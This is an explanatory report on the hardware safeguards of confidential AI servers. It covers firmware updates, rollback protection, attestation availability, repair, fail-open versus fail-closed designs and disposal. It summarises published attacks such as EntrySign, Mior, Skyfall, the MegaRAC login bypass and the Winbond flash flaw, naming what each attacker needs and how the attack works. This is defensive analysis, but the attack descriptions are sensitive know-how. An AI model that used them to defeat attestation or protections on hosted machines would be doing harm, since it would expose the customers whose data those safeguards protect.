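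Updates can't extend that choice, because Milan's permanent code can only check the kinds of signature its designers built in. The code also contains a hash of AMD's public key and accepts no other key by default. The new signatures are bigger too, with a mid-strength signature under ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standard, taking 3,309 bytes, about 34 times the 96 bytes of a common elliptic-curve signature. The storage that Linux developers already find tight for a few extra certificates would fill much faster.

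Pratishtha advises firmware developers not to assume fixed key sizes or algorithms, and says that Microsoft and the UEFI Forum will publish post-quantum guidance in stages. Microsoft issued its replacement Secure Boot certificates in 2023 and was still installing them in the second half of 2026, even though most machines needed no new chips for the change.

Chip designers can prepare by building in a second algorithm and spare root keys, though this requires extra circuitry and testing. They could also let the owner or the maker replace the root key after manufacture, but this creates another risk. An undocumented feature of this kind in Milan gave Shen and Qin one of their two routes to the seed. They recommend leaving it out of processors with versioned keys.

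## Flaws in the safeguard's own firmware, and updating it

New certificates don't help if the code that checks them has a bug. A hardware safeguard is largely software running in a protected place, and it has bugs like any other software. But its owner usually can't inspect it and may need two or three companies to cooperate to get an update.

### The software inside

A processor carries out complicated instructions by running small internal programs called microcode, which its maker can correct with updates loaded each time the machine starts. AMD's Secure Processor, which signs the attestations, starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. Asad and colleagues say that customers have to trust that this firmware has no exploitable flaws. Researchers have found several such flaws since 2025.

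Most servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the machine over a network. It runs on standby power, so it can start a server that is switched off. It can also reinstall the server's operating system or replace its firmware. Someone who takes over the controller can do much of what a person standing at the machine could do.

### A safe update, step by step

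The chip maker corrects the flawed firmware and signs it. For a server processor, it then usually sends the correction to the circuit board makers, who build it into the BIOS (the board's start-up firmware), then test and sign the result. This takes time because each board needs its own version. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) lists BIOS versions for nearly 40 groups of boards to fix one flaw.

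The device checks the signature on a new firmware image before accepting it. A plain checksum isn't enough, because anyone who alters a file can calculate a new checksum for it. Thubron's *AMD changes rules, denies researcher $10,000 bounty* reports that the updater for AMD's desktop software fetched programs over an unencrypted connection and ran them without a real signature check. AMD said in 2026 that it had added signature checks, but the researcher who reported the flaw found only a checksum.

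Old, flawed firmware also has a valid signature, so the device needs protection against rollback, the reinstallation of an earlier version. It stores a minimum version number and accepts an image only if both conditions hold:

$$\text{Verify}(\text{public key}, \text{image}, \text{signature}) = \text{valid} \quad \text{and} \quad v_{\text{image}} \geq v_{\min}$$

Intel's microcode carries a security version number. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, by Scott_R_Intel, explains that the processor refuses an update whose number is lower than the current one, and that Intel may raise the number when a release fixes a security flaw. Vendors have a reason not to raise it every time, because once it is raised, operators can't return to the earlier version if the new one makes servers crash. A careful design therefore keeps a spare copy of the old firmware and raises the minimum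 accepted number only after the new version has started properly.

The minimum firmware version must be stored where an attacker can't rewrite it. Fuses in the chip are the safest place, but a chip has a limited number of them. AMD's server processors rely more on the verifier. They let the operator return to older firmware, which then signs with a different key, as the last section described.

Much of this firmware loads only at start-up, so to update it the operator has to move or stop customers' virtual machines and restart the server. If an operator has 10,000 servers, can take 2 percent out of service at once, and needs four hours per batch including tests, the update would take 50 batches, or 200 hours. That is a little over eight days of continuous work, if nothing goes wrong.

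The restarted server produces a new attestation with the new version number, and the verifier has to refuse anything older. If the verifier doesn't raise its minimum version, a dishonest operator can skip the update. The minimum has to keep rising as new flaws are fixed. For AMD's Milan processors, a verifier needed to require at least Secure Processor firmware version 24 after a flaw that AMD fixed in December 2024, and version 29 after another flaw a year later. A verifier still requiring only version 24 would have accepted a server with the second flaw.

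### EntrySign

The December 2024 fix was for EntrySign, a flaw in how AMD processors check the signature on microcode. AMD had used a hash function that wasn't secure for this purpose, together with the published example key mentioned in the last section. An attacker who knew this could make altered microcode that passed the check.

The attacker needs administrator rights on the server, outside any virtual machine. A cloud firm has those rights, so the attack falls inside AMD's threat model. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces an advisory in which a Google team reports demonstrating the attack on four generations of processor, Zen 1 to Zen 4. The team's sample microcode made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4, but marked the result as invalid so that correctly written programs would reject it. Encryption keys depend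 on random numbers, so a malicious version could compromise them.

In April 2025, AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected products. According to a notice from the board maker MiTAC Computing, AMD had received no reports of anyone using the attack.

According to AMD, the faulty check is in the processor's read-only memory, which no update can change. The repair is instead a new BIOS that loads corrected microcode early in every boot, and this microcode checks later updates properly. On Milan and Genoa processors, new Secure Processor firmware also lets a customer confirm through attestation that the repair is in place.

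Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a machine without the new BIOS can't load newer microcode from the operating system, because it can't verify the new signature format. An older version of Linux that tries may revert the machine to the microcode in its outdated BIOS. AMD's compromise is for updated versions of Linux to load the last compatible microcode, dated 27 October 2025. If the board maker never issues the new BIOS, the machine stays on that version and misses microcode fixes for every flaw found since.

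### Mior and Skyfall

Researchers published two such flaws in November 2026. Both allow a malicious host to read data inside virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP.

Mior, an attack from a team at ETH Zurich, targets the moment when protection starts. The Secure Processor sets up a table that lists the owner and access rights of every memory page. The researchers made it write part of this table to a graphics card they controlled instead of main memory. The card returned the values that the Secure Processor expected, so start-up finished without an error while part of the real table stayed empty. The host could then switch a customer's virtual machine into debug mode and read or change its memory. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), this worked in all 1,000 attempts. The team also gave a malicious virtual machine the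 measurement of a harmless one, so its attestation was false.

The attacker has to control the hypervisor and the BIOS and have a suitable device in the server. Nobody has to open the machine during the attack, and *Mior* (2026) describes it as software-only. The team tested one processor, the Zen 5 EPYC 9135. It thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected but could not change the BIOS on those machines.

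Mior is one of several related attacks. Fabricked also misdirected the Secure Processor's writes, and BreakFAST sent the processor's reads and writes to another part of the chip. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the processor use out-of-date copies of memory and required only control of the hypervisor. AMD catalogued the flaws separately and has to repair them separately, but they all involve the same design choice, which lets the untrusted host partly configure the connections between the Secure Processor and memory. More flaws of this kind seem likely until AMD locks down all of those settings. Intel's TDX and Arm's equivalent don't use a separate processor as their root of trust, so Schlüter and Shinde conclude that Staleus doesn't apply to them.

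*SKYFALL*, a paper from ETH Zurich and Google, describes how privileged software can read data it has no right to. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache, and uses a short hash of the address to guess where an item is. Two addresses can have the same hash, and the attack uses such a match to pick up the protected data. A malicious host can deliberately make a virtual machine fail to start, which leaves part of the machine's saved state in the cache without the usual cleaning. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine whose kernel they had modified to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could reach the same point without modifying the kernel.

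Skyfall exploits gaps in the fixes AMD issued in July 2025 for related leaks, so an operator who installed every update on time in 2025 was still exposed.

AMD lists new Secure Processor firmware for Mior and new microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. It planned to give server makers the complete platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, with firmware for embedded chips to follow. Server makers were due to receive the Mior firmware only after the attack was public.

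### Management controllers

The attacks on AMD's chips assume a hostile host. A flaw in a management controller can hand an outsider some of the host's powers.

In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the controller software that AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw, which received the maximum severity score of 10, let anyone who could reach the controller's management interface bypass the login check and take full control. Affected models included HPE's Cray XD670, a server with eight Nvidia GPUs. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. It was the first management controller flaw on the list. AMI had fixed its code by March, but every server maker then had to adapt the fix to its own products.

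Supermicro's flaws were in the update check itself. In January 2025 the company released a fix for a flaw, reported by Nvidia's security researchers, that let altered controller firmware pass the signature check. In September 2025 Binarly showed that an attacker could bypass the fix, and found a second flaw that also defeated the controller's hardware root of trust on one board. The controller used information inside the firmware image to decide which parts to check, so an attacker could change what the check covered. An attacker needs administrator access to the controller first, but can then install malicious firmware that looks genuine and survives a reinstallation of the operating system.

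Operators can reduce both risks by putting controllers on a separate network that neither customers nor the internet can reach, but this doesn't help customers who are worried about the operator itself.

### When an update can't fix it

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| EntrySign | Administrator rights on the host | New BIOS, which works around the permanent code |
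| Mior | Control of hypervisor and BIOS, and a device in the server | New firmware |
| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | New microcode |
| MegaRAC login flaw | Access to the controller's interface | New controller firmware |
| Winbond flash flaw | Possession of the machine | A different chip |

The Berlin team found the Winbond flaw in its work on encrypted PCs. Some of the flash chips that store the count of wrong PINs have built-in rollback protection, which should stop a thief from restoring an earlier count. The team disturbed the power supply of two Winbond models and extracted the secret key that authenticates the count. A thief with that key can put a small circuit board in front of the chip to confirm each increase without recording it.

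Replacing the flash chip is the only way to remove the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware. Winbond has roughly 25 percent of the market for this type of flash memory, which is used in both Intel and AMD machines. The share of vulnerable machines is probably lower, because the attack works only on models with rollback protection, and the team tested two of these. The researchers suspect that others have the same weakness. The chips they tested from other makers were more resistant.

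The team also found a flaw in AMD's firmware, which sends a command to increase the count but doesn't check that the count increased. AMD could fix this with an update, but each PC maker would have to issue a new BIOS, and many of the machines are probably out of support. At the time of the report, no company had committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Microsoft announced that it would recommend six-digit PINs instead of four-digit ones.

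Owners can do better than that now by using a longer PIN. If trying every six-digit PIN takes 20 days, trying every eight-digit PIN at the same speed takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Requiring eight digits would be sensible for AI devices in clinics and shops, where nobody is going to solder in a new chip.

### From private report to installed fix

EntrySign has the best-documented timeline.

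| Date | What happened | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Google reports the flaw to AMD | 0 |
| 17 December 2024 | AMD has given its customers a fix under embargo | 83 |
| 21 January 2025 | Researchers notice that a board maker has revealed the fix | 118 |
| 3 February 2025 | AMD and Google announce the flaw | 131 |
| 5 March 2025 | Google publishes the details and tools | 161 |
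| 7 April 2025 | AMD adds Zen 5, with a server fix due that month | 194 |
| 10 June 2025 | MiTAC publishes its notice for confidential-computing customers | 258 |

Google made an exception to its usual disclosure policy to give AMD's customers more time, but the secrecy failed when an Asus download page mentioned the fix. One of the Google researchers who found the flaw wrote on a mailing list that he was seeing the patch for the first time.

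The slowest documented step is the board makers' release of BIOS updates. Supermicro said in its March bulletin that it was still testing and validating affected products, and MiTAC published its notice 175 days after AMD's fix. A notice can appear after the BIOS update, so the actual delay may be shorter.

AMD managed the order better for Fabricked, releasing server fixes before it disclosed the flaw. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes for server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025, and AMD made the flaw public on 14 April 2026, so board makers and operators had at least 120 days to prepare. Fixes for embedded chips, which go into long-lived equipment, came later again, and one model's was still due in April. Embedded fixes also came later for StackWarp, a flaw that lets a hostile host interfere with a confidential virtual machine's calculations.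 The Hacker News (2026) reported that AMD issued server microcode in July and October 2025 and planned the embedded versions for April 2026.

There seems to be no published measurement of how quickly operators of confidential servers install firmware updates. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches offers a rough comparison, covering flaws in firewalls and similar network devices that attackers were already using. Organisations fully repaired only about 54 percent of these flaws during the year, with a median time of 32 days. Operators probably update server firmware more slowly, because updates require a restart and attackers target its flaws less often.

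The last step, when verifiers start refusing vulnerable machines, has no single date for EntrySign because each verifier of AMD chips chooses its own minimum version. A verifier that waited a year after the announcement would have started refusing them on 3 February 2026, 496 days after Google's report.

### When to refuse old versions

Intel signs lists that verifiers use to check whether firmware is current, and it keeps more than one list valid at a time. By default, a verifier gets a list that is 12 months behind the newest. *Act now* (Beekman, 2025) traces how this gap grew from at most six weeks to six months for a disclosure in March 2024, and then to 12 months for one in November 2024.

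Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells verification services, but his objection is sound. Until April 2025, a verifier that relied only on Intel's signature couldn't distinguish the old list from the new one. An operator could supply the old list and delay updates for a year without the customer noticing. Intel then published a number for each list, so verifiers can now require a recent one, but they have to add that check themselves.

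Intel also has reasons to wait. It says it postponed enforcement of a 2022 update to a new target of April 2023 after partners complained and some products had problems. Early enforcement can go wrong too. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Scott_R_Intel admitted that after changes in mid-May 2025, the service required some machines to update through the BIOS when an update through the operating system should have been enough. As a result, machines whose owners had updated them correctly couldn't get the best result.

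A simple model shows what the grace period buys. Suppose half of the remaining outdated servers get the update every *h* days, so that the outdated share after *t* days is

$$r(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

| Grace period | Still outdated if *h* = 30 days | Still outdated if *h* = 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 38 percent | 72 percent |
| 6 months | 1.5 percent | 25 percent |
| 12 months | 0.02 percent | 6 percent |

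If operators are slow to update, enforcement after six weeks would cut off nearly three-quarters of the machines, and the customers on them would lose a service that may never have been attacked. Some customers might respond by switching the check off, which is worse than a late deadline. But each extra week of waiting lets fewer additional machines update in time, and machines whose board maker never issues a BIOS update will be cut off however long the grace period is.

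The model also assumes that operators are honest but slow, whereas confidential computing is meant to protect against dishonest ones. A dishonest operator will deliberately keep one outdated machine and use it until the grace period ends. A 12-month grace period therefore leaves a customer who fears the operator unprotected against a published attack for 12 months, however quickly everyone else updates.

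A single deadline for all customers is therefore a poor compromise. A provider can update a small part of its fleet in the first days and move its most sensitive customers there, with verifiers that accept only the newest version. A public chatbot can keep accepting older machines for a few months. Intel's numbered lists make this possible, because a verifier can request any list between the default and the newest. However, each customer has to choose a list number and revise it, which many won't do.

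### Who has to keep updating, and who pays

Until recently, vendors decided how long to provide updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets a minimum for products with digital elements sold in the EU, including servers, chips and industrial controllers. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for a support period that reflects how long the product is expected to be used and lasts at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Security updates must normally be free and remain available for at least ten years after release.

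These duties apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027. Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and also cover older products. A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product has to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The MegaRAC flaw would have triggered the reporting duties if they had applied in 2025. Mior wouldn't trigger them on present evidence, because the published demonstrations took place in a laboratory.

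The law has gaps for these machines. Medical devices and type-approved cars fall under other rules. For a server bought in 2026, the reporting duties apply, but the law doesn't guarantee a support period. A board maker can't repair microcode by itself, so its promise to customers depends on the chip maker. The law lets manufacturers consider the support periods of essential components when they set their own, which is realistic but could limit support for the whole product to the shortest of those periods.

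Intel stops general updates for a processor on a published date, after which it may offer owners extended servicing for a fee. On a later date, it stops assessing the processor for flaws. From the next security disclosure on, verifiers using the newest list no longer get a positive attestation result for that processor. For verifiers using the default list, this change would come later.

This works well for retiring cloud servers, because their owners have usually replaced them by then. It causes problems for a hospital whose confidential server still works. The hospital can buy a new server, pay Intel for servicing if Intel offers it, or set its verifier to accept a machine that nobody checks any more.

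## Running costs, breakdowns, repair and disposal

For as long as a hospital uses a confidential server, the safeguard slows the server, takes up staff time and causes lost hours when part of it breaks. Researchers have measured the slowdown carefully, but there seem to be no good published figures for the staff time.

### Where the lost speed goes

In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid tested a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight Nvidia Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice on the same machine, disks and GPUs, changing only whether confidential computing was on. The tests covered seven production models and several of the programs that serve models to users. Pairing the runs matters because small differences in set-up can affect performance more than confidential computing does. An early, less controlled run showed a 16 percent loss on a workload whose real loss was 2 percent,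 because a previous test had left the GPU in a bad state.

| Workload | Cost of confidential computing | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Under 1 percent of output | Almost nothing left to remove |
| One GPU, unmodified serving software | 34 to 39 percent of output | The GPU waits while each token is copied out |
| Large model on four GPUs | About 1.5 percent of output | Encrypted links between GPUs |
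| Same model on eight GPUs | About 3 percent of output | Encrypted links between GPUs |
| Training on eight GPUs | Steps 10 to 13 percent longer | Encrypted links between GPUs |

The GPU does its arithmetic at nearly full speed, and the time goes on communication. Whenever the main processor gives the GPU a piece of work, it sends a command, and confidential mode encrypts that command. Sending one took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. If a program sends *n* commands to produce the next token for each user, the added time is

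$$t_{\text{added}} \approx n \times 12\ \mu\text{s}$$

One common serving program sent about 185 commands per step, which added roughly 2.3 milliseconds in confidential mode and lengthened the measured step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Bundling the commands in advance removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made a step 2.4 times as long without bundling but only 4 percent longer with it.

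The loss of 34 to 39 percent has a different cause. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the last one is still being copied out, but in confidential mode it has to wait. Moving the copying to a separate worker program fixed this. Encrypting the links between GPUs lowered their bandwidth by 10 to 18 percent, and no software change can avoid that. The model uses these links heavily when it reads a prompt but very little when it writes the answer, so the resulting loss fell from 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens to about 1 percent for answers of 2,048.

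If a safeguard reduces output by 3 percent, an operator that needs the output of 1,000 unprotected servers has to run about 31 more. At 39 percent it needs about 640 more, so someone may well switch off a badly configured safeguard. At a loss of about 10 percent, a 90-day training run on eight GPUs would take about 100 days.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure start-up or attestation, but they found that copying data into the GPU is much slower in confidential mode, at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes a second depending on the test, compared with about 52 otherwise. Filling a B200's 183 gigabytes would take 18 to 52 seconds instead of about 4, which matters mainly after a restart. Confidential mode also blocks the direct network path between GPUs in different servers, so the training figure is weak evidence about runs that span thousands of machines. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference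 on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in output, but the larger model could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. Operators therefore have to test at their busiest hour, because this limit may not show up in an average.

### Staff work

A vendor or large operator that guards its own root key holds key ceremonies. These are scripted meetings at which several custodians together unlock the key, use it and lock it away again in front of witnesses. Each custodian holds a card that cannot unlock the key by itself. If eight people each spend four hours on a ceremony four times a year, that takes 128 person-hours, which is little for a chip maker but a lot for a hospital.

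Requiring more custodians to unlock the root key makes theft harder but delays more likely. Suppose a key has leaked, the root key is needed tonight to sign a revocation, and each of five custodians has a 70 percent chance of being reachable. If any three can unlock the root key, the chance of signing tonight is 84 percent. If all five are needed, the chance is 17 percent. If two are enough, it rises to 97 percent, but two dishonest custodians could then misuse the key.

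Inventory checks are easier to automate than seal checks, because a GPU's attestation already includes an identity number that a program can compare with the operator's list. Somebody has to look at the seals, which takes about 330 hours for 10,000 servers at two minutes each, or 1,300 hours a year if an auditor wants quarterly checks.

These tasks also add small requirements that operators can overlook. NVIDIA, for example, announced that its attestation services would require an access key from August 2025. A forgotten key can stop attestation, just as a broken server can.

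### Four services in a row

Before a confidential server receives a customer's data, several services have to work one after another. If a request needs the processor's attestation, the GPU's attestation, the verifier and the key server, and each is available 99.9 percent of the time and fails independently, the chain's availability is

$$A = 0.999^4 \approx 0.996$$

That leaves about 35 hours of downtime a year, although each service alone is down for less than nine.

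Real chains can be longer. When a customer asks Intel's Trust Authority to check both processor and GPU, it normally forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's verifier. If that verifier is unavailable, the customer gets no token (Intel, 2026). Nvidia's status page lists its verifier, its store of reference measurements and its certificate-status service separately (NVIDIA, 2025). Counting all three gives seven services in the chain, and if each were available 99.9 percent of the time, the chain would be down for about 61 hours a year. Intel offers a local verifier for the GPU's evidence, but that verifier still gets the reference measurements and certificate status from Nvidia.

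The 35-hour total holds only if the services fail at different times. If every outage overlapped completely, the total would be under nine hours. A shared cause of failure increases downtime when two parts back each other up, but reduces it when the system needs every part, although the overlapping outages are harder to work around. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a power failure in its West US region on 7 February 2026 that disrupted storage, confidential virtual machines and the service that holds customers' keys. Some of the virtual machines couldn't start because their storage was down.

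Intel's terms forbid production systems from fetching its reference data afresh for each check, so customers cache a copy. Each check then depends on fewer outside services. A copy valid for 24 hours keeps a service running through most outages, but the verifier may also keep accepting a revoked machine for up to 24 hours.

Contracts move little of the loss back to the supplier. NVIDIA (2025) provides its free attestation service for development "AS-IS", with no availability promise, and forbids its use in production. The company's general agreement for cloud services excludes outages shorter than 15 minutes from its availability calculation. A service that failed for 14 minutes every day would be down for about 85 hours a year, none of which would count. Customers should also check whether their agreement covers attestation.

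### Fail closed or fail open

Phala, a company that rents out confidential virtual machines, had an outage on the night of 29 August 2025. Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025) reports that the attestation service on one server lost contact with its certificate source. For 201 minutes, no new confidential virtual machine could start there and running ones couldn't get attestations. Phala had no alarm on that service and learned of the fault from a customer after 71 minutes. A restart fixed it. The safeguard failed closed, so nobody's data went to an unchecked machine, but the outage delayed customers who were waiting for a machine and hurt Phala's reputation.

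Fortanix stores cryptographic keys for other firms. On 9 April 2025 its key attestation, which gives customers evidence of how a key is held, stopped working. Pingoru's *Fortanix SaaS incident* (2025) shows that all of Fortanix's other services ran normally. The public notice followed on 15 April and the repair a day later. For a week customers could keep using keys but could not get that evidence, so the safeguard failed open for those who did. There is no sign that anyone exploited the failure.

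Microsoft uses both approaches in Azure. A confidential virtual machine starts only after a successful attestation. With Trusted Launch, a lighter protection for ordinary virtual machines, a failed attestation raises an alert that someone has to read.

Whether a safeguard fails open or closed also determines who bears the loss. Customers notice at once when it fails closed, and they complain to the operator. When it fails open, the risk falls on the people whose data it protected, and they may never find out. An operator judged mainly on uptime therefore has a reason to prefer failing open.

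A safeguard that fails open, letting the machine run when it can't reach its verifier, gives almost no protection against a dishonest operator, who can cut the connection at any time. An outside attacker who can block the connection can also create an unprotected hour whenever they like. A safeguard that fails closed stops the machine instead, which causes downtime. If 35 hours of downtime a year cost a clinic $500 an hour, failing closed costs $17,500 a year. If a breach would cost $5 million, failing closed is worth the money only if failing open would raise the yearly chance of a breach by more than 0.35 percentage points. Failing open may look cheaper if the only threat considered is a random intruder, who is unlikely to turn up during those 35 hours.

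When the verifier is unavailable, a workable compromise is to let existing sessions continue until their last successful verification expires and to refuse new machines in the meantime. For a private chatbot, this limits both the disruption and the security risk. A hospital that needs its records in an emergency also needs a second way to reach them, preferably on a server that doesn't use the same verifier.

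### How often accelerators fail

AI accelerators fail often enough that repair is routine. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give figures from Meta, where a training job on about 32,000 GPUs suffered 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Hardware caused 78 percent of them, with high-bandwidth memory the largest single source at 23 percent. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a smaller cluster of 504 B200 GPUs and also recounts Meta's earlier experience with its Llama 3 model. Converting each record to GPU-hours makes them roughly comparable:

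| Record | GPU-hours per interruption | Same rate on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: 419 interruptions in 54 days, up to 16,384 GPUs | About 51,000 | One every 30 minutes |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs (assuming eight per server) | About 83,000 | One every 50 minutes |
| Lablup: 17 failures in 55 days, 504 GPUs | About 39,000 | One every 23 minutes |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | About 30,000 | One every 18 minutes |

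The Meta and Lablup counts aren't quite comparable, since Lablup's includes machines that had only become slow, and 17 events is a small sample, but the rates agree within a factor of three. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* uses an illustrative rate of one failure per 50,000 hours for an H100, which is in the same range. For an operator with 50 eight-GPU servers, the Meta and Lablup rates mean between 40 and 90 interruptions a year.

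Many of these failures need no repair. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies in which some failures were resolved by restarting the job on the same hardware. Restarting resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. The share for any one operator could be anywhere in between.

In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) followed a University of Illinois system for two and a half years and found that its GPU machines were available 99.5 percent of the time. That is about 44 hours of downtime a year per machine, more than the four-service chain loses. But an operator can move work from a broken machine to a working one, while a verifier outage stops all the machines at once.

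The weakest GPU component in that study was the GPU System Processor, a small controller that takes over tasks from the driver on the main processor. Over 99 percent of its errors left the GPU unusable, and one put a machine out of service for 23 hours. The data come mostly from older A40 and A100 GPUs, but in confidential mode on the B200, encrypted commands go to the same kind of controller, so the safeguard relies on a part with a poor record.

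Some faulty machines keep running but produce wrong results. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by faulty numbers, including silently corrupted data, to seven servers, and some investigations took days. Attestation doesn't detect these faults, because a GPU that miscalculates still has its genuine key and the correct firmware.

### One failed board

When a GPU stops responding, the cloud GPU firm Modal takes the whole host out of service instead of trying to recover that GPU alone. It then either gives the host up or reinstalls it (Belotti and Chang, 2025, *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy*). If a confidential server with eight GPUs were handled this way, one failed GPU would also stop the seven healthy ones from earning money.

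*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its own machines. A monitoring system takes a machine offline, and stress tests run for many hours. A diagnostic program then picks the part that is probably faulty from more than 100 replaceable parts, a technician carries out the recommended repair, and the tests run again. Often the technician only has to unplug a part and plug it back in. If several rounds don't fix the machine, expert technicians take over.

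Diagnosis is harder in confidential mode because Nvidia switches off its detailed profiling tools so that they can't leak protected data. Asad and Grunseid had to turn on the GPU's debug mode to time individual commands. A verifier should reject a GPU in debug mode, so the operator has to move customers off the GPU before turning debug mode on and restore the normal settings afterwards.

When a technician has to open a server's case for a repair, tamper protection calls for a seal check and a second person. If the enclosure erases its keys when opened, the server restarts without them and the key server has to supply them all again. If the technician replaces the motherboard, the disk may stay locked because its key was tied to a security chip on the old board, and someone then has to find the recovery key.

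The replacement GPU has its own device key and certificate, so a verifier that works from an operator's list won't recognize it. The operator adds the new identity to the list and removes the old one. A spare that has been on a shelf for a year probably needs a firmware update as well. Finally, the server requests a fresh attestation. Intel's service can check eight GPUs in one request and returns one overall result, so if the new GPU is enrolled incorrectly, a verifier that reads only that result would probably reject the seven unchanged GPUs too.

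These steps are quick, but they are needed often. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. If those rates apply to servers, and half the failures require opening the case, an operator with 10,000 servers opens 100 to 250 a month. The earlier example of seal checks assumed about 40 a month, which looks too low for AI machines. If the anti-tamper steps add an hour of work for two people each time, they take 200 to 500 staff hours a month, or one to three full-time jobs.

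Waiting for a repair can take longer than the repair itself. On a cluster of roughly 2,000 accelerators, *SIGMA* (2025) found that repair time depended mainly on when an outside firm could service them. An operator that can't wait needs spares that are already on the verifier's approved list. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 machines in reserve, and Cui and colleagues estimated that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra. Without approved spares, staff are strongly tempted to put an unlisted machine into service and relax the check against the list.

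Every repair gives a malicious technician a chance to fit an interposer. The fleet would slowly stop working if guards kept technicians out, so reducing the number of visits helps more. If each attempt fixes the fault with probability *p*, a repair takes 1/*p* visits on average, so raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the average from 1.67 to 1.25. Google's diagnostic system reduced downtime by 18.3 percent on GPU machines and 16.1 percent on its own accelerators. It was built to save money, but fewer wrong diagnoses should also mean fewer chances to tamper.

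Advance warning of faults would let an operator schedule two trusted people for the job. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) predicted four kinds of GPU fault at ByteDance. Their system caught between a third and four-fifths of the faults, depending on the type, with median warnings of 17 to 36 hours for those it caught. In live use for one type, four out of five alerts were right, and each false alert required staff to carry out a migration, tests and an inspection.

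### Safeguards that break unnoticed

Safety hardware that acts only in an emergency can stay broken unnoticed for years until it is needed, whereas a failed GPU stops a job within minutes, so somebody notices. A hidden fault of this kind turned the power failure in West US into an outage. The backup generators started as designed, but a fault in a control system prevented the datacentre's load from switching to them, and the batteries ran out after a few minutes.

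A robot's emergency stop has the same weakness. Its contacts can weld shut, or a wire can short, and the arm works normally until somebody presses the button and it keeps moving. Suppose such hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and a full test every *T* hours finds and repairs them. Just after a test, the chance that the stop is broken is close to zero. It grows to about λ*T* just before the next one, so the average probability of failing on demand is

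$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

With one hidden failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), this gives 0.0044, or about 0.4 percent. Take a company with 1,000 robots, each of which has a real emergency once in ten years, so that there are 100 emergencies a year:

| Time between tests | Chance that the stop fails when needed | Failed stops a year |
|---|---|---|
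| 1 month | 0.04 percent | 0.04 |
| 1 year | 0.4 percent | 0.4 |
| 3 years | 1.3 percent | 1.3 |
| 10 years | About 4 percent | About 4 |

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts rarely used safeguards into levels by their average probability of failing when needed, and the boundary between its two lowest levels is 1 percent. Testing the button every three years instead of every year moves it from the second-lowest level to the lowest, even though the hardware is unchanged.

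The test also has to be a real one. Someone has to press the button while the arm is moving, confirm that the motors lose power and measure how far the arm travels before it stops. Pressing it on a stationary robot doesn't test the brakes. If the yearly test finds only 90 percent of hidden failures and the other 10 percent remain until the company replaces the equipment after ten years, the average probability is

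$$0.9 \times 0.0044 + 0.1 \times 0.044 \approx 0.008$$

That is almost twice the figure for a perfect test.

With yearly tests, duplicating the circuit reduces the probability of failure to about 0.05 percent if a tenth of failures affect both channels, as in the earlier example of shared causes. But one working channel is enough to stop the arm, so pressing the button doesn't reveal whether the other has failed. Well-designed safety controllers compare the two channels every time the stop operates and prevent a restart if they don't match. On older equipment, the tester has to check each channel separately.

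Testing 1,000 robots for ten minutes each would take 2,000 hours a year if done monthly, against about 170 if done yearly. Monthly tests would prevent about 0.4 failed stops a year, or one for every 4,600 or so extra hours of testing. That time is easier to justify if a failed stop usually crushes a worker than if it usually damages a workpiece. Controllers that test themselves at every start-up find most electrical faults with almost no extra work, so the manual test is needed mainly for brakes and buttons.

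Each ordinary press of a robot's stop button also partly tests it. As the robot's software improves and makes fewer mistakes, people press the button less often, so faults in the stop go unnoticed for longer and scheduled tests matter more.

### Disposal

An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but other parts of a server keep theirs. Disks hold models and logs, and the management controller's storage may hold passwords and network settings. The quickest way to wipe an encrypted disk is to erase its key, which makes the data unreadable in seconds. This works only if no other copy of the key exists, so the operator also has to delete it from the key server and its backups.

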